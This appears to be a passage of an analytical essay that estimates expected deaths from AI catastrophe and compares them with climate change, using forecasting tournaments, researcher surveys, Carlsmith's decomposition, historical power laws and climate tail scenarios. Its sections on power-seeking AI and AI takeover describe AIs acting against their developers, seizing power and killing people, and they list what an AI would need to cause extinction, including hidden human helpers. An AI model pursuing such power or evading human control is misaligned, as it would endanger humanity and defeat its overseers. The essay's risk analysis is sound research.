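The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a later, smaller study of 22 people, whom the organisers chose because they disagreed about AI risk. The "concerned" participants, all of them experts, predicted a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The "skeptical" participants, mostly superforecasters, predicted 0.12%. Existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse that left humanity with fewer than a million people, or with almost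 no economy, for at least a million years.

The two sides looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best they found was whether independent testers would conclude that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow their 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. The skeptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was about how soon that harm could happen.

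### How accurate were the forecasters?

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared them with the forecasts. The experts and the superforecasters had both underestimated AI. On three benchmarks, or standard tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, AI systems scored far higher than most participants expected. The largest surprise came in July 2025, when AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across all four questions, the experts gave what happened an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%.

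This is not a strong reason to prefer the experts' higher estimates of extinction, because experts forecasting in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters across all the questions. On some topics, such as green technology, the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. The participants who did best on the near-term questions were also neither more nor less worried about extinction than those who did worst.

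An extinction forecast depends on how fast AI will advance and what very capable AI would do to humanity. The tournament's benchmark results have so far tested only forecasts of the speed of progress, not forecasts of whether people would keep control of a superintelligence. In the LEAP forecasts, the risk of catastrophe is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. If the same factor held for extinction, a superforecaster who had expected slow progress and now expected rapid progress would move from 0.38% to about 1.9%, still below the experts' original 3%.

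Forecasters have since raised their expectations of how important AI will be. In spring 2026, LEAP repeated a 2025 question about AI's importance by 2040, on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and the rise of humans at level 10. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

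Experts may still be underestimating the pace of progress. In the same survey wave, their median forecast was that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled human 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR had already measured an Anthropic model at 3.1 hours.

More of the tournament's questions are due to be answered in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a probability of 1% and experts 9%. The answers will test medium-range forecasts about AI, but not forecasts of extinction.

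### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys reach far more people than tournaments do. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conference proceedings. It asked 1,321 of them how likely they thought progress in AI was to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question did not specify a time frame. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high probabilities.

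AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods says that everyone who completed the survey answered two questions about outcomes of this kind, and that the questions came in four versions. The median answer was 5% for three versions and 10% for the fourth. AI Impacts considers this strong evidence that researchers see a risk of about 5% or more, because a quirk of wording is unlikely to have affected all four versions in the same way.

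The version with the 10% median, however, was about extinction or disempowerment through human *inability to control* AI. This is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it cannot be more likely than the outcome from all causes together. Different people saw the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, with hundreds of people in each group, so chance alone probably does not explain why one median was double the other. Mentioning a specific danger seems to have made people think it more likely. Researchers' answers therefore support "several percent" better than they support any exact figure.

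Some researchers object to the whole approach. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich said that many of the questions came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that somebody will eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. The 5% median does not depend on this assumption, because it comes from a question about AI advances in general.

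A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?", and let them answer in their own words. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that extinction was not the researchers' main concern. This is compatible with the 5% median, because researchers can give extinction some probability when asked and still worry more about something else.

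The estimates depend as much on who is asked as on the question. The organisers of a public event about AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a similar question, and the median answer was about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. People who attend such an event are likely to be worried already, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also notes that the organisers had changed the wording slightly and that AI had advanced a great deal since 2023.

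### Breaking the question into steps

The best-known decomposition is by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith considered one route to disaster, in which AI systems seek power that people never meant them to have, and estimated its probability by 2070. Each step has a *conditional* probability, meaning the probability that it happens if all the earlier steps have happened:

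| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform humans at important tasks, make plans and understand how power works | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and use such systems | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than systems that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
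| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. Their power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith therefore estimated the risk at about 5%, and in 2022 raised the figure to more than 10%.

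The main advantage of this method is that it shows where two people disagree. Someone who accepts every number except the third, and gives that step 10% instead of 40%, gets a total of 1.3%. The two can then focus their argument on how hard it is to build safe systems. The steps also make the estimate easier to update. Someone who becomes certain of the first step gets about 8% without changing any other number.

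But small changes in the probabilities of the steps can change the total a lot. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points gives a total of 12%, and lowering each by ten points gives less than 2%. Few people could defend their estimate of such a step to within ten points. When other researchers reviewed Carlsmith's report and estimated the probabilities themselves, their totals ranged from well under 1% to more than 70%.

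Critics also argue that long chains make a danger look too small. An analyst can give each of many steps a moderate probability and get a tiny product without noticing. People often forget, for example, that if the first four steps have happened, the world is already in serious trouble, and the fifth is more likely than it would seem today. The total may also be too low because the chain leaves out other routes to catastrophe, such as terrorists using AI to design a virus. But it may instead be too high, since an analyst who believes in the conclusion can just as easily choose six high numbers.

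### Extinction, disempowerment and deaths

None of Carlsmith's six steps requires AI to kill anyone, except perhaps the trillion dollars of damage. Humanity could lose power permanently and go on living, both in his scenario and under the "disempowerment" in the AI Impacts survey. If a researcher gives 5% to "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" and thinks the two are equally likely, the chance of extinction is 2.5%. With 8.3 billion people in the world, that means about 208 million expected deaths from extinction, instead of the 415 million if the whole 5% were for extinction. The survey had no question about how researchers would divide their probability between the two, so calculating expected deaths from their answers requires guessing.

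The figures also differ in their deadlines and in how many deaths they require:

| Source | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | Experts: 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid progress |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | AI experts 12%, superforecasters 2.1% |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people survive | 2100 | AI experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% |
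| Adversarial collaboration | Extinction or lasting collapse | 2100 | Concerned 20%, skeptical 0.12% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | Researchers 5% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | 5%, later more than 10% |

Carlsmith's 5% covers one kind of AI disaster over half a century, while the researchers' 5% covers every kind over all future time, so the matching figures don't mean that they agree.

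Organisers can avoid part of this problem by asking about deaths directly. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, did so in a survey of experts between April and July 2026, which it describes in *AI and the Future of National Security*. The institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 40% of the experts gave at least a 5% chance of 10 million deaths by 2050, which is only about 0.1% of humanity. The survey shows that many experts take a disaster of that size seriously, but it is not evidence about whether the toll could be a hundred or a thousand times higher.

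### Similar events in the past

For many risks, the best starting point is the *base rate*, the frequency of similar events in the past. An insurer who knows only a house's type can start with how often houses of that type burn down. Forecasters should take base rates seriously. In the Persuasion Tournament, individual forecasters could not beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, partly because many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen.

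Base rates work reasonably well for estimating the risk of a catastrophe from any cause. The Black Death may be the only event of the past thousand years that killed a tenth of humanity within about five years. One such event per thousand years implies a chance of about 7% between now and 2100. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave a similar estimate of 9%.

The estimated probability of an AI catastrophe depends on which events are treated as similar to it. One option is to use the whole history of the human species. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, reasoned that humans would be unlikely to have survived some 200,000 years if natural hazards were very dangerous. They concluded that the chance of natural extinction is probably below one in 87,000 per year, or less than 0.1% by 2100. But advanced AI did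 not exist for nearly all of that time, so humanity's long survival is little evidence that AI is safe.

Another option is to count only the years in which people have been trying to build AI. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for events that have never happened. If n years have passed without the event, the chance that it happens within the next m years is:

m / (n + m + 1)

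AI research began as a field in 1956, 70 years ago, and 2100 is 74 years away, so the rule gives 74 / 145, or 51%. This is as unconvincing as 0.1%, because it comes almost entirely from the record being short. The same rule would have given alarming results for every new technology in its early decades.

Other reference classes are no better. People who are worried about AI often point to species that died out when more intelligent ones arrived, while sceptics point to earlier technologies that were wrongly predicted to end the world. Choosing between these comparisons requires a view on whether advanced AI is more like a new species or a new technology, which is the question the two groups disagree about.

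### Are the numbers only opinions?

In *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), the data journalist Amanda Shendruk rejects all such figures, calling a probability of doom "a hunch with a percent sign". Like Jake Gold, Shendruk objects that such a number is not based on data, and adds that people accept it because of the reputation of whoever announced it. Shendruk quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write that forecasters of AI extinction have no special knowledge or evidence that would make their hunches more credible than anyone else's. Even AI Impacts acknowledged signs that the researchers it surveyed were not accurate forecasters.

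Shendruk is right that these figures are opinions, even when they come from a large sample or are broken down into steps. Carlsmith's estimate combines six opinions instead of relying on one, and a reference-class estimate depends on an opinion about which events are similar.

Shendruk goes too far, though, in saying that combining forecasts merely turns "baseless numbers into a single baseless number". On the tournament's resolved questions, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. Combining forecasts cancels out individual errors, at least when the forecasters have some relevant knowledge and do not all make the same mistake. But most of the tournament's forecasters underestimated AI progress, and nobody can check whether they also share an error about extinction.

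Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, gives a different defence in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Karger says that people who argue about AI policy already assume the risk is large enough to matter, but rarely state how large they think it is. Published forecasts give them a common starting point. Experts and superforecasters "might both be wrong", Karger says, but readers can at least say whether they are more or less worried than the forecasters, and why.

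A stronger version of this reply is that nobody can avoid assigning a probability, because every decision implies one. Suppose a government refuses to spend $1 billion on a measure that would halve the risk of extinction from AI. If it values each of 8.3 billion lives at only $1 million, the refusal makes sense only if the risk is below about one in four million. Officials who refused because they consider every estimate guesswork would still be acting as if they knew the risk was that low.

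However, the officials may refuse because they doubt that the measure would work, and their refusal would then be little evidence of how likely they think extinction is. A decision to spend the money would show only that they put the risk above one in four million. The median superforecaster's 0.38% is thousands of times higher than that, so for this decision it doesn't matter whether the superforecasters or the experts are right. A comparison with climate change requires more precision, because an eightfold difference in the probability of extinction can change which danger has the higher expected deaths.

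## How much of the total comes from the worst outcomes?

Calculating expected deaths from a catastrophe requires both its probability and the share of the population that would die. Most forecasts about AI give only a minimum for that share, so a catastrophe that kills "more than 10%" of humanity could leave seven billion survivors or almost none. Published climate totals mostly describe the average result of a model that leaves out famine, war and social collapse. In both cases, the total depends on how quickly the probability of a disaster falls as its death toll rises.

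### Minimum figures from threshold forecasts

Two threshold forecasts are enough to calculate a minimum. Suppose a forecaster gives one probability for extinction and another for any catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Extinction is one kind of catastrophe, so the chance of a lesser catastrophe is the difference between the two. Everyone dies in an extinction, and at least 10% die in a lesser catastrophe:

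minimum expected share killed = P(extinction) + 10% × [P(catastrophe) − P(extinction)]

The Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked for both probabilities by 2100. The median AI expert's answers give:

3% + 10% × (12% − 3%) = 3.9%

The median superforecaster's answers give:

0.38% + 10% × (2.13% − 0.38%) ≈ 0.56%

At today's population, these shares are about 324 million and 46 million people. Both are minimums because the formula treats every lesser catastrophe as killing exactly a tenth of humanity and leaves out smaller disasters. If lesser catastrophes killed half of humanity on average, the experts' figure would be 7.5% and the superforecasters' about 1.3%.

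The 3.9% figure may not be the typical expert's view, because applying the formula to the median answers does not necessarily give the median of the experts' own minimums. Suppose three experts give extinction and catastrophe chances of 0.1% and 12%, 3% and 4%, and 10% and 20%. Their median answers are 3% and 12%, as in the tournament, so the formula gives 3.9%. But their own minimums are about 1.3%, 3.1% and 11%, which have a median of 3.1% and a mean of 5.1%. Applying the formula to the mean answers does give the correct mean. An analyst who has the individual forecasts should calculate each person's minimum before averaging.

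Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives separate medians for the fifth of each group that scored best at predicting other participants' forecasts:

| Group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Minimum share killed | Part due to extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 12% | 3% | 3.9% | 77% |
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 0.56% | 68% |
| Top fifth of AI experts | 3% | 0.24% | 0.52% | 47% |
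| Top fifth of superforecasters | 1.82% | 0.088% | 0.26% | 34% |

The top experts' minimum is less than a seventh of the figure for all experts, and extinction no longer accounts for most of it. The lower figure may not mean that the top experts understand AI better. There are only five people in the group. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was, which lowers a person's score even if the worry is justified.

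A comparison with nuclear war shows how much the chance of extinction matters. The superforecasters gave a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 a 4% chance, almost twice that of an AI catastrophe, but gave nuclear extinction only a 0.074% chance. The minimum for nuclear war is therefore about 0.47%, slightly below the 0.56% for AI. The AI figure is higher only because the superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe was more likely to kill everyone.

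The minimum is much weaker when forecasters have answered only the catastrophe question. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 expert medians were a 2% chance of catastrophe under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress, which imply an expected share killed of at least 0.2% and 1%, respectively. The true figures could be up to ten times as high if most such catastrophes killed nearly everyone, and higher still if smaller disasters added many deaths.

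### How many people would die in an AI takeover?

Ryan Greenblatt estimated severity directly in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. "Takeover" here means that AIs acting egregiously against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive at the time in expectation, with about a 25% chance of literal extinction. Greenblatt calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative, but breaks the guess into parts that others can dispute.

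The largest danger in the analysis is industrial expansion. AIs with complete power and no interest in people would probably kill them as a by-product of that expansion, for instance by using up the living world for energy and materials. But Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would delay the expansion by less than a year, and probably by less than a month, and would reduce the resources the AIs could eventually use by less than a billionth. AIs that cared even slightly about humans might therefore spare them.

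Greenblatt gives about an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to spare humanity. Some concern for people might remain from training, or another powerful party, such as an alien civilisation the AIs expect to meet, might reward them for sparing humanity. A slight motive might still not be enough, for example if several AIs were competing and none could risk a delay. Greenblatt puts the chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity at 25%, including a 15% chance of extinction. Expansion would kill about 30% of people in expectation.

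AIs might also kill people during the takeover itself, to improve their chances of gaining or keeping power, and failed attempts by earlier AIs could cause mass deaths too. Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of people, because they would have more to fear from human resistance. Greenblatt estimates that if industrial expansion did not cause extinction, the struggle for power would kill about 25% of people in expectation, with a 5% chance of extinction. Greenblatt adds an 8% chance that AIs would kill many people because they actively wanted to, and a 4% chance that they would kill everyone for this reason.

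Together these routes make extinction about 25% likely. In the other 75% of takeovers, about 35% of people die on average:

25% × 100% + 75% × 35% ≈ 51%

About half of the expected deaths therefore come from extinction and half from futures with survivors. Combining this with Carlsmith's later estimate of a more than 10% chance of catastrophe from power-seeking AI gives expected deaths from AI takeover of more than 5% of humanity, or over 415 million people.

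Greenblatt's definitions make the result slightly higher than an ordinary count of deaths. They include people whom an AI changes into someone very different without their consent, and they include extinction up to 300 years after the takeover. A count that stopped in 2100 would miss some of these deaths.

A reader who replied to the notes accepted the argument's structure but put the chance that AIs would care about humans "even a little bit" at no more than 10% to 15%. The reader argued that training an AI to care about people in a way that protects them would be difficult, and that developers who managed it would probably have prevented the takeover as well. If the reader is right, industrial expansion kills nearly everyone in most takeovers, and the expected share killed rises to roughly 90%.

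That is less than twice Greenblatt's figure. Estimates of the probability of a catastrophe differ much more. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of people who disagreed about AI, the concerned group's probability was more than 150 times the skeptical group's. So when two estimates of expected deaths from AI are far apart, different probabilities of takeover are more likely to explain the gap than different estimates of how many people a takeover would kill.

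### Killing everyone and killing nearly everyone

*Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Vermeer, 2025) describes an attempt to find out whether an AI could exterminate humanity if it tried. Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American research organisation RAND, worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They then looked for scenarios that would prove them wrong.

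They concluded that even a nuclear war with every existing warhead would probably leave survivors. They could not rule out extinction through engineered disease or through deliberate, extreme heating of the planet. But neither could happen by accident, and an AI would face great obstacles in carrying out either one. It would need to have extinction as a goal, control the necessary physical systems, have human helpers who kept its actions secret, and keep going after society had collapsed. Some communities would also isolate themselves. Forecasters in the Persuasion Tournament similarly argued that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to reach the millions of people who live in remote places.

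Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI that had permanently taken control would not need to act quickly. It would also no longer need to hide. In Greenblatt's main route to extinction, people die as a side effect of something else, so the AI need not have extinction as a goal. Vermeer's obstacles are therefore most convincing for an AI that attacks while humans still run the world.

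Whether a few people survive makes almost no difference to expected deaths. Vermeer calculates that a disease which killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, enough for the species to recover. The death toll would still be 99.99% of the toll from extinction. The Persuasion Tournament, however, would class this as a catastrophe rather than extinction because more than 5,000 people would survive, and the minimum formula would count it as killing 10% of humanity. Someone persuaded by Vermeer should lower their probability of extinction but lower their estimate of expected deaths by much less, unless an AI that failed to kill everyone would also leave a large share of humanity alive.

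### Extrapolating from past wars

Some researchers estimate severity from the record of past disasters. Small wars are common and very large ones rare, and above a certain size the pattern often resembles a *power law*:

P(X ≥ x) = (m / x)^α

Here X is the number of people an event kills, m is the smallest toll the law covers, and α, the *tail index*, measures how fast the probability falls as the toll x rises. An event ten times as deadly is a tenth as likely if α is 1, and a fortieth as likely if α is 1.6, a typical value for wars.

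The tail index also determines which events cause most of the expected deaths. When α is above 1, the smaller events the law covers kill more people in total than the largest ones because they happen so much more often, but when α is below 1, the largest events kill more. When α is 1, events that kill between one and ten million people contribute as many expected deaths as events that kill between 100 million and a billion.

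Grilo (2024), in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, fitted power laws to conflict deaths from 1400 to 2000. Conflict never killed as much as 1% of humanity in any of those years, so estimating the risk of extinction means extending the curve to tolls over a hundred times larger than any recorded. A power law fitted to roughly the deadlier half of the years implies an extinction risk of about 0.012% a year. One fitted to only the 32 deadliest years implies a risk of nine in a trillion a year, because the probability of higher tolls falls much more steeply once a year's deaths exceed about 0.1% of humanity.

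Grilo prefers the smaller number because the deadliest years most closely resemble an extinction. Grilo argues that only extraordinary evidence would justify raising this estimate to a decent chance that a conflict involving AI, engineered disease or nuclear weapons would kill everyone.

The data are too weak for such a precise conclusion. The deadliest years fall in the first half of the 17th century, during the Thirty Years' War, so the 32 points may largely describe one war. The points also depend on a correction for missing records. Peter Brecke, who compiled the data, guessed that his records include only 3% to 5% of the actual deaths in 1400, and stressed that this was a rough guess. Without the correction, the deadliest years would be those of the two World Wars. When Grilo tried 111 types of curve instead of only power laws, the median extinction risk was zero. Some of the curves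 gave a risk of 5% a year, which is so high that humanity would almost certainly have died out long before 2000.

Aaron Clauset, who studies the statistics of war, had raised a more general objection to an earlier analysis by Grilo, *Can a war cause human extinction?* He argued that the far end of the curve contains so few wars that it can seem to bend downwards by chance, even if the true curve is a power law throughout. Clauset called calculations like Grilo's "fun, but they are not science". Grilo replied that the true curve has to bend somewhere, because no war can kill more people than exist. That is correct, but it does not determine whether the bend comes at the death of 1% of humanity or 90%.

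*Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* uses a different set of disasters, those since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the population, and finds that they follow a curve with a tail index of about 1. On that curve, a toll of 1% occurs about twice a century, and a toll of 10% about once in five centuries. Extending the curve to 100% would put the chance of extinction at one in 5,000 a year, more than 20 million times Grilo's figure. This extrapolation is no more reliable than Grilo's, but the gap between them shows that the historical record does little to settle how likely extinction is.

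New technology may also have changed the curve. Stephen Clare and Rani Martin suggest in *How bad could a war get?* that people in earlier centuries may have lacked the means to fight a war that threatened extinction. Nuclear weapons existed for only about the last 55 of the six hundred years in Grilo's data, and no two countries used them against each other in that time. The data therefore cannot show how deadly a nuclear war between countries, or a war with superintelligent AI, would be.

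The dispute matters for AI because a steep power law conflicts with common forecasts. The median expert in the Persuasion Tournament gave a 3% chance of extinction. With a tail index of 1.6, that would imply a 120% chance of a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Either the extinction forecast is far too high, or AI disasters do not follow the pattern of wars.

Many people who fear superintelligence expect AI outcomes to split into two groups, with few deaths in one and nearly universal death in the other. Wars end at every size because armies run out of soldiers and money or meet resistance they cannot overcome. Humanity would stop an AI weaker than itself, perhaps early, but an AI that had overcome all resistance would not face that limit. This argument is a reason to distrust the war data, but it does not establish that a powerful AI would kill people. Greenblatt's estimates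 also do not split cleanly, since many takeovers in that analysis kill some people and spare others.

The tournament's forecasts fall between these two positions. The median expert thought extinction was a quarter as likely as a catastrophe of any size, which corresponds to a tail index of about 0.6. The superforecasters' index is about 0.75. Both are below 1, so on these forecasts the largest disasters contribute the most expected deaths.

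Grilo's historical extrapolation can make expected deaths from AI tiny only for someone who is almost certain that it applies. Suppose someone is 99% confident in the extrapolation and its negligible risk, and gives 1% to a model in which AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction this century. The combined probability of extinction is 0.1%, or 8.3 million expected deaths, and practically all of those deaths come from the model this person thinks is wrong.

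### The dismal theorem

Economists have had a similar argument about climate change. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes future warming as having a *fat tail*, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly, as in a power law, instead of almost vanishing, as in a bell curve. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, estimates that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air will warm the world by about 3 °C. But there is an 18% chance that the warming would exceed 4.5 °C.

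The economist Martin Weitzman showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that a fat tail can make the expected loss infinite, a result he called the "dismal theorem". A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a loss of 1 has a probability of 1/2, a loss of 2 has a probability of 1/4, a loss of 4 has a probability of 1/8, and so on. Each loss is twice as large as the one before and half as likely, so the expected loss is:

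(1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/8 × 4) + … = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + …

The sum grows forever, although very large losses are extremely unlikely.

In Weitzman's argument, the fat tail comes from ignorance. Even if possible temperatures followed a bell curve, scientists would have to estimate its width from limited evidence. Once they allow for the chance that the curve is wider than it looks, extreme warming becomes much more likely than under any single bell curve. Weitzman combined this with a common assumption in economics, that losing a dollar hurts more the poorer a person is, without limit as income approaches zero. People today should then be willing to give up almost anything to reduce even a tiny chance of complete ruin.

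William Nordhaus, who created the DICE model that Bressler later used, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the result depends on special assumptions. The tail has to be fat enough, and the harm has to grow without limit as income approaches zero. If either condition fails, the expected loss is finite. He added that the same reasoning would justify unlimited spending against any remote danger to civilisation, such as a huge asteroid strike, and that people do not behave as if they believed this.

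Expected deaths cannot be infinite, because a disaster cannot kill more people than exist. If a loss of 1 in the example stands for a million deaths, the losses reach the world's population after 13 doublings, and the expected toll is about 7.5 million. But a one-in-16,000 chance of eight billion deaths still adds as much to this total as a one-in-two chance of a million deaths. Nordhaus's reply shows that the total is finite, but not that rare disasters are a small part of it.

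### Extreme climate scenarios

Kemp and colleagues argue that researchers have neglected the worst climate outcomes. The IPCC found few estimates of the total global effects of 3 °C or more of warming, although the world's current path leads to between 2.1 °C and 3.9 °C by 2100. A review of 2,143 papers on climate and health found that only 9% discussed the more extreme effects in any detail, including the effects of famine, migration or conflict.

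"Climate Endgame" defines a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of humanity together with severe disruption of systems such as food supply. It identifies the most likely causes of mass death as famine, extreme weather, war and diseases carried by insects and other animals, which could reinforce one another. The chance that maize production in the four largest growing regions falls by more than 10% in a given year rises from 7% at 2 °C of warming to 86% at 4 °C. Such a shortage would not kill a large share of humanity by itself, but governments might respond by banning food exports, and hungry countries might collapse or go to war.

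Kemp and colleagues do not estimate the probability of such a chain of events, so their work cannot supply a number for the formula. It does give good reasons to think the probability is above zero. An analyst who counts only deaths from heat implicitly assumes that it is zero.

Around six billion people could starve by 2100 if the world warmed by 8 to 12 °C or more, according to *International risk of food insecurity and mass mortality in a runaway global warming scenario* (Richards, Gauch and Allwood, 2023). This estimate is probably too high because it keeps the area of cropland constant, so farmers never move to land that warming has made more suitable. So much warming by 2100 is also very unlikely, since on current policies even 6 °C seems to have a chance well below 1%. At a probability of one in a thousand, the scenario would add six million expected deaths.

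Human extinction from climate change is less likely still. A runaway greenhouse effect, in which warming causes more warming until the planet is uninhabitable, would need a carbon dioxide concentration of at least 3,000 parts per million, about seven times today's level. Burning all the fossil fuels that people could realistically extract would not reach it. The world has been more than 17 °C warmer than today several times without losing all life. Rough models that take this into account give a chance of no more than about one in 100,000 that the direct effects of warming would cause extinction. Vermeer's team also judged that ordinary climate change could not cause extinction, because some people would survive even if they had to move to the poles.

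A one in 100,000 risk of extinction amounts to about 83,000 expected deaths. Indirect effects are harder to assess. For example, climate change could contribute to a war between nuclear powers. If that raised the risk of extinction to one in 1,000, which seems very high, the expected deaths would be about 8.3 million.

Billions of people could die without humanity going extinct, so the evidence against extinction does not resolve Kemp and colleagues' concern. In some simulations, for example, a very high concentration of carbon dioxide breaks up the low clouds that shade parts of the ocean, which adds about 8 °C of warming. That could kill hundreds of millions of people and leave the survivors in a much worse world. Cleaner energy has made that concentration much harder to reach, so the scenario deserves a low probability, but it still belongs in the estimate.

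A single scenario of this kind can change the climate total a great deal. Suppose there is a 1% chance that warming leads to famines and wars that kill 2 billion people by 2100:

1% × 2,000,000,000 = 20,000,000 expected deaths

Bressler estimates that 2.4 °C of warming would cause 9 million deaths from temperature by 2100. Adding 20 million expected deaths from a scenario with a 1% chance of happening roughly triples that figure, and the scenario then accounts for more than two thirds of the total. With Bressler's estimate of 83 million deaths for 4.1 °C, the same scenario accounts for only about a fifth.

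The 1% is only an illustration. Death records and climate models don't show whether the chance is 1%, 0.1% or 3%. A 0.1% chance would add 2 million expected deaths, and a 3% chance would add 60 million. Leaving out the worst climate outcomes amounts to giving them a probability of zero. An analyst who includes them has to choose a probability by judgment, as Hubinger did for AI.

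## Which number comes out larger?

The simplest comparison treats extinction as the only way AI kills people. With 8.3 billion people in the world, Hubinger's 10% gives 830 million expected deaths. The median AI expert's 3% in the Persuasion Tournament gives 249 million, and the median superforecaster's 0.38% gives about 32 million.

The 2026 LEAP forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute imply only a range of expected deaths, because they cover catastrophes that could kill anywhere from a tenth of humanity to everyone. The median expert gave such a catastrophe a 10% chance if AI progress is rapid, which implies between 83 million and 830 million expected deaths, and a 2% chance if progress is slow, which implies between 17 million and 166 million.

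The climate totals run from 5 million deaths, which is WHO's rate over 20 years, to Parncutt's billion.

### The break-even probability

Expected deaths from AI equal those from climate change when the probability of extinction, multiplied by the population, equals the climate total. Dividing both sides by the population gives the *break-even probability*:

break-even probability = expected climate deaths / population

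Bressler's total of 83 million deaths with 4.1 °C of warming is 1% of the world's 8.3 billion people. If that total is right and AI has more than a 1% chance of killing everyone, expected deaths are higher from AI than from climate change.

| Climate deaths | Where the total comes from | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | WHO's rate over 20 years | 0.06%, or 1 in 1,660 |
| 9 million | Bressler, 2.4 °C | 0.11%, or 1 in 920 |
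| 40 million | A round figure between Bressler's two totals | 0.5%, or 1 in 200 |
| 83 million | Bressler, 4.1 °C | 1%, or 1 in 100 |
| 1 billion | Parncutt | 12%, or 1 in 8 |

These figures assume that the AI disaster leaves no survivors. If it killed half of humanity, every break-even probability would double.

The break-even probability is useful because it doesn't require an exact chance of extinction. Someone who can't choose between 3% and 20% gets the same ranking for every climate total up to 83 million, but if the choice is between 0.1% and 1%, they have to look more closely at the climate estimates.

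### Where the order changes

The next table compares a range of AI estimates with the same five climate totals. Each cell shows which danger has more expected deaths and how many times larger its total is. Bold type marks the cells where climate change has the larger total. The highest and lowest rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's study of people who disagreed about AI risk, which asked about existential catastrophe. The table counts every existential catastrophe as extinction, which makes the AI estimates in both rows slightly too high.

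| AI estimate | Expected deaths from AI | 5 million | 9 million | 40 million | 83 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned group, 20% | 1.66 billion | AI, 332× | AI, 184× | AI, 42× | AI, 20× | AI, 1.7× |
| Hubinger, 10% | 830 million | AI, 166× | AI, 92× | AI, 21× | AI, 10× | **Climate, 1.2×** |
| Tournament experts, 3% | 249 million | AI, 50× | AI, 28× | AI, 6× | AI, 3× | **Climate, 4×** |
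| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 83 to 830 million | AI, 17× to 166× | AI, 9× to 92× | AI, 2× to 21× | Equal, or AI up to 10× | **Climate, 1.2× to 12×** |
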